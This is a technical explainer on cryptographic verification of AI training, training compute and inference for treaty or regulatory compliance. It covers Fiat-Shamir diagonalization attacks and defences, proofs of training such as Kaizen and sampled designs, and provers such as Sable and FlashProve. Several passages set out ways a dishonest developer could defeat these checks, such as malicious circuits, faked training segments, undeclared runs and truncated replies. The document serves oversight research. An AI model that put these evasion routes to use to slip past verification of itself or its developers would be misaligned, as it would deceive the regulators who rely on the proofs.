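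The circuit C\* from the toy protocol can still compute the puzzle, but it is too small to solve it, so it can't compute ρ. The prover has enough time to solve the puzzle outside the circuit, and might try to pass the solution in through the witness, as it did with the digest. But α is a commitment to the witness, and the puzzle is a hash whose input includes α, so the prover learns the puzzle only after fixing the witness. Putting the solution into the witness would change α and produce a new puzzle.

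### How the puzzle works

Bitcoin's puzzle, which is to find an input whose hash begins with a certain number of zeros, isn't suitable. If it takes about ℓ attempts to solve, a single guess succeeds with probability about 1/ℓ. A cheat could build one fixed guess into C\* and then vary the witness until the guess was right. If ℓ is 2^25, this would take about 34 million tries, which is far too few for security.

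Arnon and Yogev need a puzzle that nobody can solve with much less than ℓ work, except with negligible probability, even after a long preparation before seeing it. Their simple construction uses a hash tree:

1. Write the list (z, 1), (z, 2), and so on up to (z, ℓ/2).
2. Build a hash tree over the list and call its top rt.
3. Hash z and rt together, and use the result to select λ random entries of the list.
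4. Reveal the hash path from each selected entry to the top. The solution consists of rt and these paths.

Building the tree takes about ℓ hashes. With ℓ = 2^25 and λ = 256, the list has 2^24 entries, so the verifier checks 256 paths of 24 hashes each, or about 6,000 hashes instead of 34 million.

Suppose that a cheat makes t₁ hash queries before seeing the puzzle and t₂ afterwards, where t₂ is at most ℓ/4. Arnon and Yogev prove that the cheat solves the puzzle with probability at most

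(t₁ + t₂ + 1) / 2^λ.

The first term covers the chance that the queries made in advance included the right z, which is a random string of λ bits. If they didn't, ℓ/4 queries can compute at most half of the ℓ/2 entries, so the probability that all λ selected entries are among those computed is at most 1/2^λ. The cheat can change the tree to get a new selection, but at most t₂ times. The final 1 allows for a last blind guess. With λ = 256, even 2^100 queries in advance give a success probability of about 2^−156.

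At 32 bytes per hash, those 256 paths take up to 192 KiB, which is a lot to add to a succinct proof. Moni Naor suggested a version that replaces the one large puzzle with many small Bitcoin-style puzzles. For the same ℓ and λ, there are 512 puzzles, each needing about 2^16 attempts. A prover can guess one solution fairly easily, but not most of them. The solutions take about 1 KiB in total, and the verifier checks them with 512 hashes. A recursive circuit only has to perform these checks, so recursion remains practical.

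The amount of work the prover must do depends on the circuit. A language model with 13 billion parameters performs roughly 26 billion additions and multiplications for each word or word fragment it processes. A puzzle harder than that circuit would take nearly 800 times as long as one with ℓ = 2^25. The computation needed for the proof itself also grows with the circuit, so the longer puzzle may be acceptable, but Arnon and Yogev's figures don't show whether it is for circuits of this size.

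### What the XFS proof covers

The security proof for XFS uses a modified random oracle model in which everyone can query the oracle, including the circuit C, which does so through special gates. The toy attack breaks the ordinary transform in this model. XFS withstands every attack in the model if the underlying protocol has three messages and the first message determines the witness.

The proof again replaces one hash value with a fresh random one. This step failed for the ordinary transform when C could compute the hash. The replacement is harmless if C never queries the oracle at that input, and with XFS C can't, because the input contains s, which C can't find. The verifier's program might also make the query. To prevent this, the formal version of XFS starts the hash input with a string of zeros the same length as the verifier's program, since a program can't make a query longer than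 itself. Arnon and Yogev expect that real systems could shorten or drop this padding.

The theorem doesn't apply to GKR, which has many rounds. GKR also needs a short description of the circuit, and a circuit that contains a random oracle has none. Arnon and Yogev argue that the 2025 attack doesn't use this description, so XFS should stop it. Their argument is reasonable, but it covers only one attack and doesn't prove that GKR with XFS is sound. Arnon and Yogev also acknowledge known limits on building succinct proofs in their model, and their theorem doesn't require the proof to be succinct.

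XFS does not stop two older attacks. The first is based on the stronger version of Barak's protocol, which limits how long the prover's committed program may run. XFS works for the simpler version, where the designer can make the puzzle take longer to solve than that limit. In the stronger version, the limit grows faster than any polynomial, so an honest prover couldn't solve a puzzle that exceeded it. The second is the attack of Bartusek and colleagues, which works because the succinct proof inside their contrived hash tree makes it possible to check a hash value without computing it. The model doesn't account for such proofs.

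### Hash functions with a security proof

Correlation intractability is a property of hash functions that can be used to prove the transform sound without a random oracle. Canetti and colleagues showed that no hash family can have it for every rare relationship between inputs and outputs, but a particular protocol needs it only for the relationship that would let a prover cheat.

The sumcheck protocol illustrates this relationship. In the earlier example, the true sum was 12 and the honest first message was the polynomial 8X³ + 2X + 1. A prover who falsely claims 13 could send 8X³ + X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. The two polynomials agree only at X = 1, so 1 is the only bad challenge for this message. The transform is safe in this round if nobody can find a false polynomial whose hash is one of its own bad challenges.

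Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian built hash functions of this kind in 2019 from homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on encrypted data. The security of these functions depends on learning with errors (LWE), the assumption that certain systems of noisy linear equations are hard to solve. Chen and colleagues explain that the length of the hash function's key depends on how fast one can compute the bad challenge for a given message, so the designer must fit the function to the protocol.

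This approach has worked for GKR itself when there is no private witness. *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE* (Jawale, Kalai and colleagues) gave a sound one-message version under a strong form of LWE. For a circuit of depth D with S gates and N inputs, the proof length is D times a power of log S, and the verifier's time is (D + N) times a power of log S. Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2022) obtained a similar result for a variant of GKR from a strong form of the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is that related powers in a mathematical group are hard to recognise.

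*Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?*, by Chen, Lombardi and colleagues, contrasts correlation intractability with the older random oracle model. The random oracle model is meant to justify the transform in general, whereas correlation intractability allows complete proofs for carefully chosen protocols and hash functions.

A private witness is a problem because the prover sends only a short commitment to it. In the 2025 attack, C\* output (41, 40) on the witness the prover had committed to, so the bad challenge was 41. But a short commitment to a long witness matches many other strings. C\* could give a different output on each, and each output has its own bad challenge. Nobody can feasibly find a second matching witness, but because others exist, the commitment no longer determines a short list of bad challenges for the hash to avoid.

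### Barriers for statements with a private witness

The statements that matter for compliance are usually claims that a private witness exists which passes some efficient check. Problems of this type are called NP. Freitag and Wichs (2026) restate a 2011 barrier, due to Gentry and Wichs, for succinct one-message arguments about all of NP. No black-box reduction can prove adaptive soundness for such arguments from a falsifiable assumption. A black-box reduction, the usual kind of security proof, turns any successful attacker into a solver for the hard problem without looking at the attacker's code. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient referee could confirm that somebody had broken it. Nearly all standard assumptions in cryptography are falsifiable, including the hardness of factoring.

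Freitag and Wichs note that recent constructions avoid the barrier, but these require public parameters longer than the statement and stronger versions of the assumptions.

In *Why “Fiat-Shamir for Proofs” Lacks a Proof?*, Bitansky, Dachman-Soled and colleagues found further barriers to proving the transform itself secure. They showed that no black-box reduction from a standard assumption can prove one hash function safe for every three-message proof. They proved similar results for many individual protocols, and for Micali's succinct arguments even when the prover must choose the statement first. They stress that the transform may still be secure in these cases, but a proof would need new assumptions or techniques that use the attacker's code.

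Researchers have made more progress by giving up adaptive soundness. Guan and Yogev's result for Micali's construction needs only LWE and a commitment scheme with an unusually strong binding property. *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a candidate construction and treats the general question under standard assumptions as still open. *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026) relies on a new assumption that a weak system of arithmetic can't prove certain facts about the difficulty of proofs. A non-adaptive guarantee doesn't cover a developer who writes the circuit after seeing the hash function.

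In *Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs*, Ganesh and Weiss (2026) extend the method to protocols with several rounds in which the verifier reads only parts of the prover's messages. They require "doom checkability", which means that one can efficiently tell whether an unfinished conversation will lead the verifier to reject. They show that one family of protocols meets this condition and obtain zero-knowledge arguments, but don't claim that the proofs are succinct.

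### A regulator who sends the challenges

A regulator can avoid all these difficulties by running the interactive protocol, where C\* can't predict the challenge.

*zkComposer* (2026) describes an interactive protocol for proofs about machine-learning models. The prover first commits to its input and to the random polynomials that hide the input, and the verifier releases each random value only after receiving the prover's previous message. The paper calls this interaction impractical in typical deployments, where the Fiat-Shamir transform is standard.

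The delay may be tolerable for an occasional inspection, but a provider couldn't accept it for every answer a chatbot gives. In a circuit with a thousand layers of 2^20 values each, the sumcheck protocol takes about 40 rounds per layer, or 40,000 in all. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the two sides spend about 33 minutes waiting for messages, on top of the prover's computing time.

To stop diagonalization, the regulator has to send fresh randomness in every round, after the developer's message for that round. Bitansky and colleagues describe a two-message form of the transform, in which the regulator sends one random number at the start, as a seed that selects a hash function from a large family. This doesn't stop diagonalization, even if the developer has to fix the circuit before seeing the seed, because the circuit can contain the procedure for the whole family and read the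 seed from the witness, just as C\* reads its own digest.

When the regulator picks the challenges, the proof convinces only the regulator. A developer who knew the challenges in advance could produce a record that looks just as valid, so an outsider has to trust that the regulator picked each challenge after receiving the developer's message. The regulator's signature would show that it vouches for the record, but a regulator that colluded with the developer could sign a false one.

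Several treaty partners could generate the challenge together. Each would commit to a secret random number. They would reveal the numbers only after the developer sends its message, then add them up to get the challenge. The sum is unpredictable if at least one partner is honest and keeps its number secret until then. Each partner can therefore rely on its own contribution, but all of them have to take part in every round.

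A live proof also can't be used inside a recursive proof. A circuit could repeat the regulator's arithmetic on the recorded messages, but it couldn't check that the challenges were random or that they came after the developer's messages. To cover a long training run, the regulator would have to take part in a separate proof for each step or in one very large proof for the whole run. The developer could join the steps with Fiat-Shamir proofs and make only the last proof live, but the inner proofs would then be exposed to the same attacks.

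Checking later is just as hard. A state that joins a treaty five years later can't verify an old record and would need a new session. The developer would have to keep the weights and training data for that long and still be willing to cooperate.

The available machine-checked work applies more directly to proofs with a live verifier than to one-message proofs. Kim's bounds for GKR leave out the Fiat-Shamir transform. They also assume that the verifier can read the whole input, so they don't cover the commitment that would keep a developer's weights private. Kim mentions other projects that have begun to model one-message verifiers in the proof assistant Lean. One of them, for the proof system Longfellow, assumes a trusted circuit, so it doesn't cover the 2025 attack, which depends on a dishonest circuit author.

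## Proofs of training and of training compute

Live challenges work poorly for long training runs, and most designers of proofs of training have turned to recursive proofs, which depend on the Fiat-Shamir transform. Their systems can prove full training steps for models with about ten million parameters and fine-tuning steps for models with billions, but nobody has proved a frontier training run.

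### The statement

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of data (the forward pass), works out how each weight affected the error (the backward pass) and changes the weights to reduce that error. The claim in a proof of training is normally that a committed model came from running a declared learning algorithm on a committed dataset (Liang, Guo and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT*, 2026).

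Write W₀ for the initial weights, W_t for the weights after step t, and B_t for the batch used in that step. The prover claims that

W_t = F(W_{t−1}, B_t) for every t from 1 to T,

where F is the declared update rule and T is the number of steps. It also claims that every batch comes from the committed dataset and that W_T matches the commitment to the finished model. The data and weights belong to the witness, so the verifier sees neither.

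The statement must also fix where W₀ came from. Otherwise a developer could take a finished model, train it for one more step and truthfully prove a one-step run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) mentions an even simpler trick, declaring that the trained weights were the random starting point. To prevent both, Shavit suggests that developers generate the initial weights from a short seed with a known pseudorandom generator.

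Most existing systems prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs carried out. GPUs round their results as they go, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Finite-field arithmetic is exact, so the prover first converts the model to whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that this difference is acceptable for inference but not for training, where the goal is to show which operations the hardware performed.

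### From the proof to a compute figure

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a small training run. The model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps on 491,520 tokens (words or word fragments) per step.

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass: one carries the error back to the layer below, and the other finds the change to the weights. That makes about six operations per weight per token, so the count is:

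- 6 × 124 million = 744 million operations per token
- 744 million × 491,520 ≈ 3.7 × 10^14 operations per step
- 3.7 × 10^14 × 18,000 ≈ 6.6 × 10^18 operations for the run

This leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another. The EU AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk is about 10^25 operations, roughly 1.5 million times as many.

Training compute depends on the model size, batch size and number of steps, so the statement being proved has to include these or a total calculated from them. A verifier can't estimate the number of steps from the length of a recursive proof, which is the same for ten steps as for a million.

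A developer may want to keep the model's architecture secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have each step's proof carry a running total:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t,

with the condition that the total never exceeds a published limit. This adds only one addition and one comparison per step, and the architecture can stay private.

The compute figure covers only the declared run. A developer that trained two models can prove an accurate figure for the smaller one and never mention the other. The figure also leaves out abandoned attempts and any models used to prepare the data.

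### Kaizen

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, an early attempt to prove every step of a deep network's training. For each step, the developer makes a GKR-style proof that the new weights follow from the old ones, then recursively combines it with the proof for all earlier steps. After every step, the developer has a commitment to the current weights and one short proof that covers the run so far, so it doesn't need to decide in advance how long to train.

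Abbaszadeh and colleagues make recursion more efficient in several ways, including by using polynomial commitments that the prover can aggregate. They report that Kaizen is 43 times as fast as generic recursive proofs and needs at most 1/224 of the memory.

They tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. Proving one step took 22 minutes. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check, however many steps it covered. Liang and colleagues cite a lower proving time for Kaizen, about 15 minutes per step.

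A single pass through 50,000 images would take 3,125 steps. Proving all of them would take about 48 days at 22 minutes per step, or about 33 days at 15 minutes per step.

### Later systems

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extended the approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, using the same weights each time. It also uses the sumcheck protocol and recursion. Other groups have worked on fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The table's figures for Kaizen and SUMMER come from the papers on those systems, and Xia and colleagues collected the figures for the others.

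| System | What it trains | Proving time | Checking time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per step | 103 ms |
| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12 million parameters | 70 seconds per step | 20 ms |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA weights for models of 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step | Not listed |
| VFT | LoRA weights, model size not reported | 17–31 seconds per step | Under 200 ms |
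| VeriDP | Models of up to 11.2 million parameters, with a privacy procedure | 0.3–8.5 seconds per training example | Not listed |

The hardware and security levels differ between systems, so the table doesn't show which is the most efficient. For example, VeriLoRA's results come from a data-centre GPU and VeriDP's from a single processor core.

VeriLoRA's models are the largest, but its proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training steps. The prover must account for every intermediate value and every gradient (how a weight affects the error, as computed in the backward pass). Xia and colleagues report that for a model of 7 billion parameters, one LoRA step needs about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

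None of these results comes close to the scale of a frontier run. Training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly six million times as many as the GPT-2 run above. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proofs of training would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

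Some researchers avoid the overhead by not proving the training steps. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) doesn't verify the whole training process, and Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model scores. Neither method can support a claim about how much compute training used, because a score doesn't show how many steps produced it.

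### Proving only a sample of the run

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the individual steps but proves only a random sample of them:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the initial weights and a private specification of the training procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six tables of numbers per layer at every step and link the results in a chain. A device on the network also hashes the traffic between machines.
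3. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which freezes it, and only then reveals the random seed that selects what to check.
4. The developer reruns the selected parts on its GPUs. It then uses a zkVM to prove that the values match the commitments and that sampled operations were correct.

For a large matrix product, the auditor would check 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of all the entries are wrong, the sample misses them with probability at most about 0.99^4605, or 10^−20. The design has no comparable guarantee against smaller deviations.

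Compute limits are easier to check, because a developer can hide a lot of computation only by changing a large part of the run. Suppose it trains on twice as much data as it declared. Half of the steps then use undeclared data, and the chance that seven random checks all miss them is 1/2^7, or less than 1%. The network device would reveal extra steps, because the machines exchange data at every step.

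Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the commitments and other changes to training would add 2–10% to the cost of a run like Llama 3.1's. A full-step proof, even with sampled entries, would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run this way would cost $1.4 billion, so they propose a mix of mostly smaller checks for about $326,000. They estimate that proving a single step without sampling inside it would involve 5.5 × 10^18 constraints (equations that the prover must satisfy), which would take the same 1,024 GPUs about 174 years at their assumed speed.

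Nobody has built this system. Its designers think a working version is possible in about three years and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in the GPUs' own arithmetic for a model of at least a million parameters. They say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The basic design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Both are increasingly important at the frontier.

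### Which attack conditions these systems meet

The abstracts for Kaizen and SUMMER don't mention the Fiat-Shamir transform, but both systems very probably use it because they are recursive, which rules out a live verifier.

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor reveals the seed only after the developer's commitments are frozen. This live step stops the developer from predicting the sample, but it doesn't protect the zkVM proof from diagonalization, because the zkVM's internal challenges come from Fiat-Shamir and the developer already knows the seed when it makes the proof.

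Recursion usually requires the proved circuit to contain the challenge hash, but the abstracts for Kaizen and SUMMER don't confirm that their circuits do. The zkVM in the sampling design has built-in components for SHA-256 and for Poseidon, its main hash function, and it combines proofs recursively, so that design clearly supports computations that include hashing.

**Does the prover commit to intermediate values?** Kaizen's prover commits to the weights after each training step. This resembles the defence of cutting a deep circuit into shallower pieces, but if each piece checks the previous proof, it still contains a hash computation. The abstract doesn't state whether the prover also commits to values within a step. SUMMER's prover also makes commitments for each step, but the abstract doesn't specify what they contain. Xia and colleagues describe the large-model provers in their survey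 as committing to a witness that includes the intermediate values, which would block the basic GKR attack.

The six tables per layer in the sampling design fix intermediate values of the training run, not the values inside the proof system that the GKR attack depends on.

The most important question is who writes the circuit. The abstracts for Kaizen and SUMMER leave this open, as does the survey's account of VeriLoRA and VFT. If the regulator writes the circuit for a training step and the developer supplies only data and weights, the attacks that use a malicious circuit don't work. If the developer writes it, perhaps to keep its architecture secret, testing wouldn't expose a malicious version.

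In the sampling design, the program that runs in the zkVM is public and is the same for every model. The developer supplies the specification, and the auditor sees only its hash. The specification lists operations such as matrix products and activation functions, so it is much more limited than an ordinary program. But neural-network layers can imitate logic gates, so restricting the operations doesn't by itself rule out a specification that computes a hash.

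Kaizen most closely resembles the system that Khovratovich and colleagues broke. It is GKR-style and almost certainly uses Fiat-Shamir, and its witness has plenty of room for a hash value. Whether the 2025 attack applies depends on the commitments within each step and on who writes the circuit. The sampling design is further from the published attacks, because its program is public and its zkVM doesn't use GKR. Its security analysis still relies on the random oracle model, so it doesn't rule out a new attack of the same kind.

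### Checking a training transcript

A verifier can also check training without a succinct proof. Shavit proposes that the developer keep a training transcript of the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later copy. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the verifier accepts a small difference.

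The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues studied had 18 segments of 1,000 steps each. Suppose that a developer fakes six of them and the verifier repeats three at random. All three will be genuine with probability

(12 × 11 × 10) / (18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 27%,

so the verifier catches the developer 73% of the time. If the developer knows in advance which three the verifier will pick, it can fake the other fifteen safely.

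Shavit's scheme also needs unpredictability at the chips. Each chip would record a hash of the weights in its memory at random times, because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before a recording.

Choi and colleagues add tests that take less compute and cover every segment. Language models temporarily do better on data they have just seen, so a genuine copy of the weights should do unusually well on the batches from the segment before it. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the training run. They detected fake copies made by blending the weights of two real ones.

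These tests don't reveal undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Repeating the training segment where the data was used does reveal it, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. They describe their methods as heuristics, without a proof of security. The verifier also needs either suitable hardware and access to the developer's secrets, or a computing cluster that both sides trust.

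One part of the scheme uses the same idea as Fiat-Shamir. A dishonest developer might choose initial weights close to a finished model, or order the data so that training leads where it wants. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive both the initial weights and the order of the data from the seed

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), s_rand),

where H is a public hash function, d₁ to d_a are the training examples, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. Changing one example gives a completely different seed. The developer can try billions of values of s_rand, but a useful starting point or data order should be far too rare to find that way.

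The argument treats H as a random oracle, and Choi and colleagues leave the search for a realistic replacement to future work. The published diagonalization attacks don't apply directly, because they fool a verifier who checks a short proof, whereas this verifier repeats part of the training. The scheme also requires the developer to have all the data, or at least each large batch of it, before training on it, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training.

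Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that is intermediate between transcripts and proofs. The developer commits to intermediate results during training, and trusted hardware later repeats randomly chosen parts. The system slows training by 11–36% and, for a 14-billion-parameter model, needs 179–304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Xia and colleagues suggest replacing the trusted hardware with zero-knowledge proofs of the chosen parts, but it is still unclear how many parts a verifier would have to sample.

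## Proofs of inference and of model properties

Researchers have come much further with proofs of inference than with proofs of training. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove single replies from a model with 400 billion parameters. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a prover for models with about 32 billion parameters. Both systems use the Fiat-Shamir transform, but the verifier can work out the circuit for a known model in advance from its published architecture, which leaves the developer much less room to supply a malicious circuit.

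### What a proof of inference has to state

The basic claim is that the model with a certain published fingerprint gave this output on this input. Solberg writes it as

y = F(W, x, r),

where x is the prompt, W the weights, r a random seed and y the reply. The verifier knows everything except W, for which it has a commitment.

The seed matters because chatbots usually choose each token at random from the likely ones. Suppose three tokens have weights of 50, 30 and 20. A random number from 0 to 49 selects the first, 50 to 79 the second, and 80 to 99 the third. A provider could therefore control which token is selected by picking the number. In Sable, the client sends its own random number, and the seed is a hash of that number, the prompt, the weight commitment and the settings. A provider can still refuse requests until it gets a seed it likes, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

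The statement also needs a rule for when a reply ends. Without one, the first half of a valid reply would also be valid, and the provider could cut answers short. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a complete but shorter one. Providers often put instructions before the user's prompt. The client has to see these, because a hidden instruction changes the statement being proved.

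### How to prove one pass through a transformer

A language model computes with fractions, so the prover first replaces it with a version that uses whole numbers. For example, the prover can store a weight of 0.37 as 95, in units of 1/256, and a value of 1.5 inside the network as 24, in units of 1/16. Their product is 95 × 24 = 2,280, in units of 1/4,096, or about 0.557. The exact answer is 0.555.

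The numbers would keep growing, so the model rounds them as it goes. To divide 2,280 by 256 and round to the nearest whole number, the prover supplies the quotient 9 and the remainder 104. The proof then shows that

2,280 + 128 = 9 × 256 + 104

and that the remainder is between 0 and 255. Without the second check, the prover could claim a quotient of 5 with a remainder of 1,128.

Finite fields add another risk, because an equation can hold in the field but be false for ordinary whole numbers. In the field of 97 elements, for example, 50 + 60 is 13. Two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, use fields larger than any value in the model. Sable uses a field of about 2^31 elements, where arithmetic is faster, and Solberg proves for each step that the numbers stay small enough to avoid this problem. For instance, a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2^29.

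Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which suits the sumcheck protocol well. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random row coordinate, say 2, and a random column coordinate, say 3, and the extension of C equals 100 at that point. We can get the same number from A and B:

- The extension of A at row coordinate 2 is −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6).
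- The extension of B at column coordinate 3 is −2 × (5, 7) + 3 × (6, 8) = (8, 10).
- Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

If the prover had changed an entry of C, the two results would almost certainly differ. Multiplying two 5,120 × 5,120 matrices takes about 1.3 × 10^11 multiplications, but the random point reduces the claim to a sum of 5,120 products, which sumcheck checks in 13 rounds.

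Functions such as softmax need lookup tables. Sable subtracts each score from the highest one and looks up an exponential for each difference. Scores of 7, 5 and 4 give differences of 0, 2 and 3. If the table stores 1,024 × e^(−x), rounded to whole numbers, the entries are 1,024, 139 and 51. Dividing them by their sum gives shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

To show that the answers came from the table, the prover combines each input and its answer into a single number, using random coefficients from the verifier, and does the same for every table row. Suppose three lookups give the numbers 12, 35 and 35. The verifier picks a random Z, and the prover shows that

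1/(Z − 12) + 1/(Z − 35) + 1/(Z − 35) = 1/(Z − 12) + 2/(Z − 35).

In this method, called LogUp, the left side has a term for each lookup, and the right side has a term for each table row, multiplied by the number of times the prover used that row. An invented answer with the number 41 would add 1/(Z − 41) to the left side, and no table row could match it. Sable uses GKR to add up the fractions, with the same kind of fixed circuit that Succinct uses in its zkVM.

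LogUp fails if there are too many lookups. In the field of 97 elements, 97 copies of the false term add up to 97/(Z − 41), which is 0. Running 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B takes about 7 × 10^11 lookups, more than 300 times the size of Sable's field, so Sable splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30.

In Sable, the prover commits to the weights once and reuses that commitment for many proofs. For each proof, it also commits to every layer's intermediate results before deriving any challenge. It then starts from the reply and works back to the prompt. Finally, it opens the commitments at the points where the sumchecks ended.

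### Proving times and proof sizes

By 2024, proof systems could handle language models. ZKML translated models into circuits for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system. zkLLM combined sumcheck with its own lookup method and proved inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported proofs about 185 times as fast as ZKML's. *ZKTorch* (2025) covers a wider range of models by translating 61 common layer types into ready-made proof components, and it combines the resulting proofs into one.

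*DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of 2,646 seconds per token for ZKTorch on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. This estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but the prover already has the whole reply, so it can run all the tokens through the model in a single pass, as Sable does.

The table's zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). The Sable and zkGPT figures come from Solberg.

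| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Proof method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s per inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Sumcheck and lookups, elliptic-curve commitment |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 s | Not listed | Not listed | Large-field proof with special layouts for nonlinear functions |
| ZKTorch | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 s per token | Not listed | Not listed | Ready-made components, elliptic-curve commitment |
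| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | Sumcheck, GKR for lookups, hash-based commitment |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 s per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Interactive oracle proof compiled with hash functions |

The systems use different hardware and do different amounts of work. FlashProve's model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and by default FlashProve's proof checks only one token of the reply. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

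Proving a reply still takes far more computing than generating it. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. A provider couldn't prove all its traffic at these rates, but it could prove a sample. If it recorded every reply and an auditor then picked one in a thousand at random, proving those replies would add roughly 4–9% to its computing.

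Sable also has a serious limitation for closed models, because it isn't zero-knowledge and each proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights. Solberg estimates that someone could reconstruct all the encoded weights from about 19,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights. Its provider takes about 39 minutes to produce a commitment that covers roughly 16 million requests.

Both systems' proofs cover the whole-number version of a model, which doesn't always agree with the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions have the same most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. A provider can truthfully use a Sable proof for its replies only if it serves the whole-number version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to remove this restriction by proving replies from ordinary serving software, including its usual number formats and random sampling. In a test on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters,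 the system needed 450 seconds of GPU time.

A faster method checks only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a sampling protocol in which the provider commits to all the values computed during inference and then reveals those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. The protocol replaces cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how clearly the values from different models differ, so it gives a weaker guarantee.

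### A proof that a model passed a test

A proof about a model's score consists mostly of proofs of inference. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to prove a model's outputs on a dataset and package the proofs into an attestation. The attestation shows that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated level of accuracy or fairness on public inputs.

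Suppose a regulator has written a multiple-choice test with four questions and requires at least three correct answers. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights. The regulator publishes a commitment to the questions and the answer key, which are 2, 1, 1 and 4. It then gives the test to the developer, whose model answers 2, 3, 1 and 4. The proof has to establish four things:

1. The questions and answer key match the regulator's commitment, and the weights match the developer's.
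2. The model with these weights gives the answers 2, 3, 1 and 4.
3. Comparing the answers with the key gives the marks 1, 0, 1 and 1.
4. The marks add up to at least 3.

The second step is the expensive one. For the third, let d be the difference between an answer and the key, and c the mark. The prover supplies a number u and shows that

d × c = 0 and d × u = 1 − c.

If the answer is right, d is 0 and the second equation forces c to be 1. If it is wrong, d is nonzero and the first equation forces c to be 0. On the second question d is 2, and in the field of 97 elements the prover can use u = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 97.

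In the last step, the prover subtracts the required mark from the total and looks up the result in a table containing 0 to 4. Here the result is 3 − 3 = 0, which is in the table. A total of 2 would give −1, which is 96 in this field and so not in the table.

The developer has to commit to its weights before it sees the test, because otherwise it could train the model on the answers. The regulator also needs to know that the developer serves the model that passed. Proofs of inference for ordinary replies connect the tested model to the deployed one if they use the same weight commitment. Both proofs then apply to the whole-number version of the model, whose score can differ from the original's. Solberg measured differences of up to 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, for two Qwen3 models.

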